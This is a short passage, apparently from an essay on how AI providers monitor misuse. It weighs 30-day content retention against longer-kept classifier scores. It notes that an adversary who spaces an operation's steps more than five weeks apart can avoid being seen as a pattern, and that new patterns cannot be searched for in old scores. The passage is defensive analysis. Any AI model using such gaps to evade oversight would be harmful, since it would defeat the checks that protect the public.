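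Even if a provider keeps content for 30 days, an adversary who leaves five weeks between the steps of an operation may prevent it from ever seeing them together, as long as no early step triggers a flag. Classifier scores are kept much longer and reveal less about the user, so they are a reasonable compromise for recognising repeat offenders. But if investigators discover a new pattern in December, they can't look for it in scores from March, because no classifier was measuring it then.
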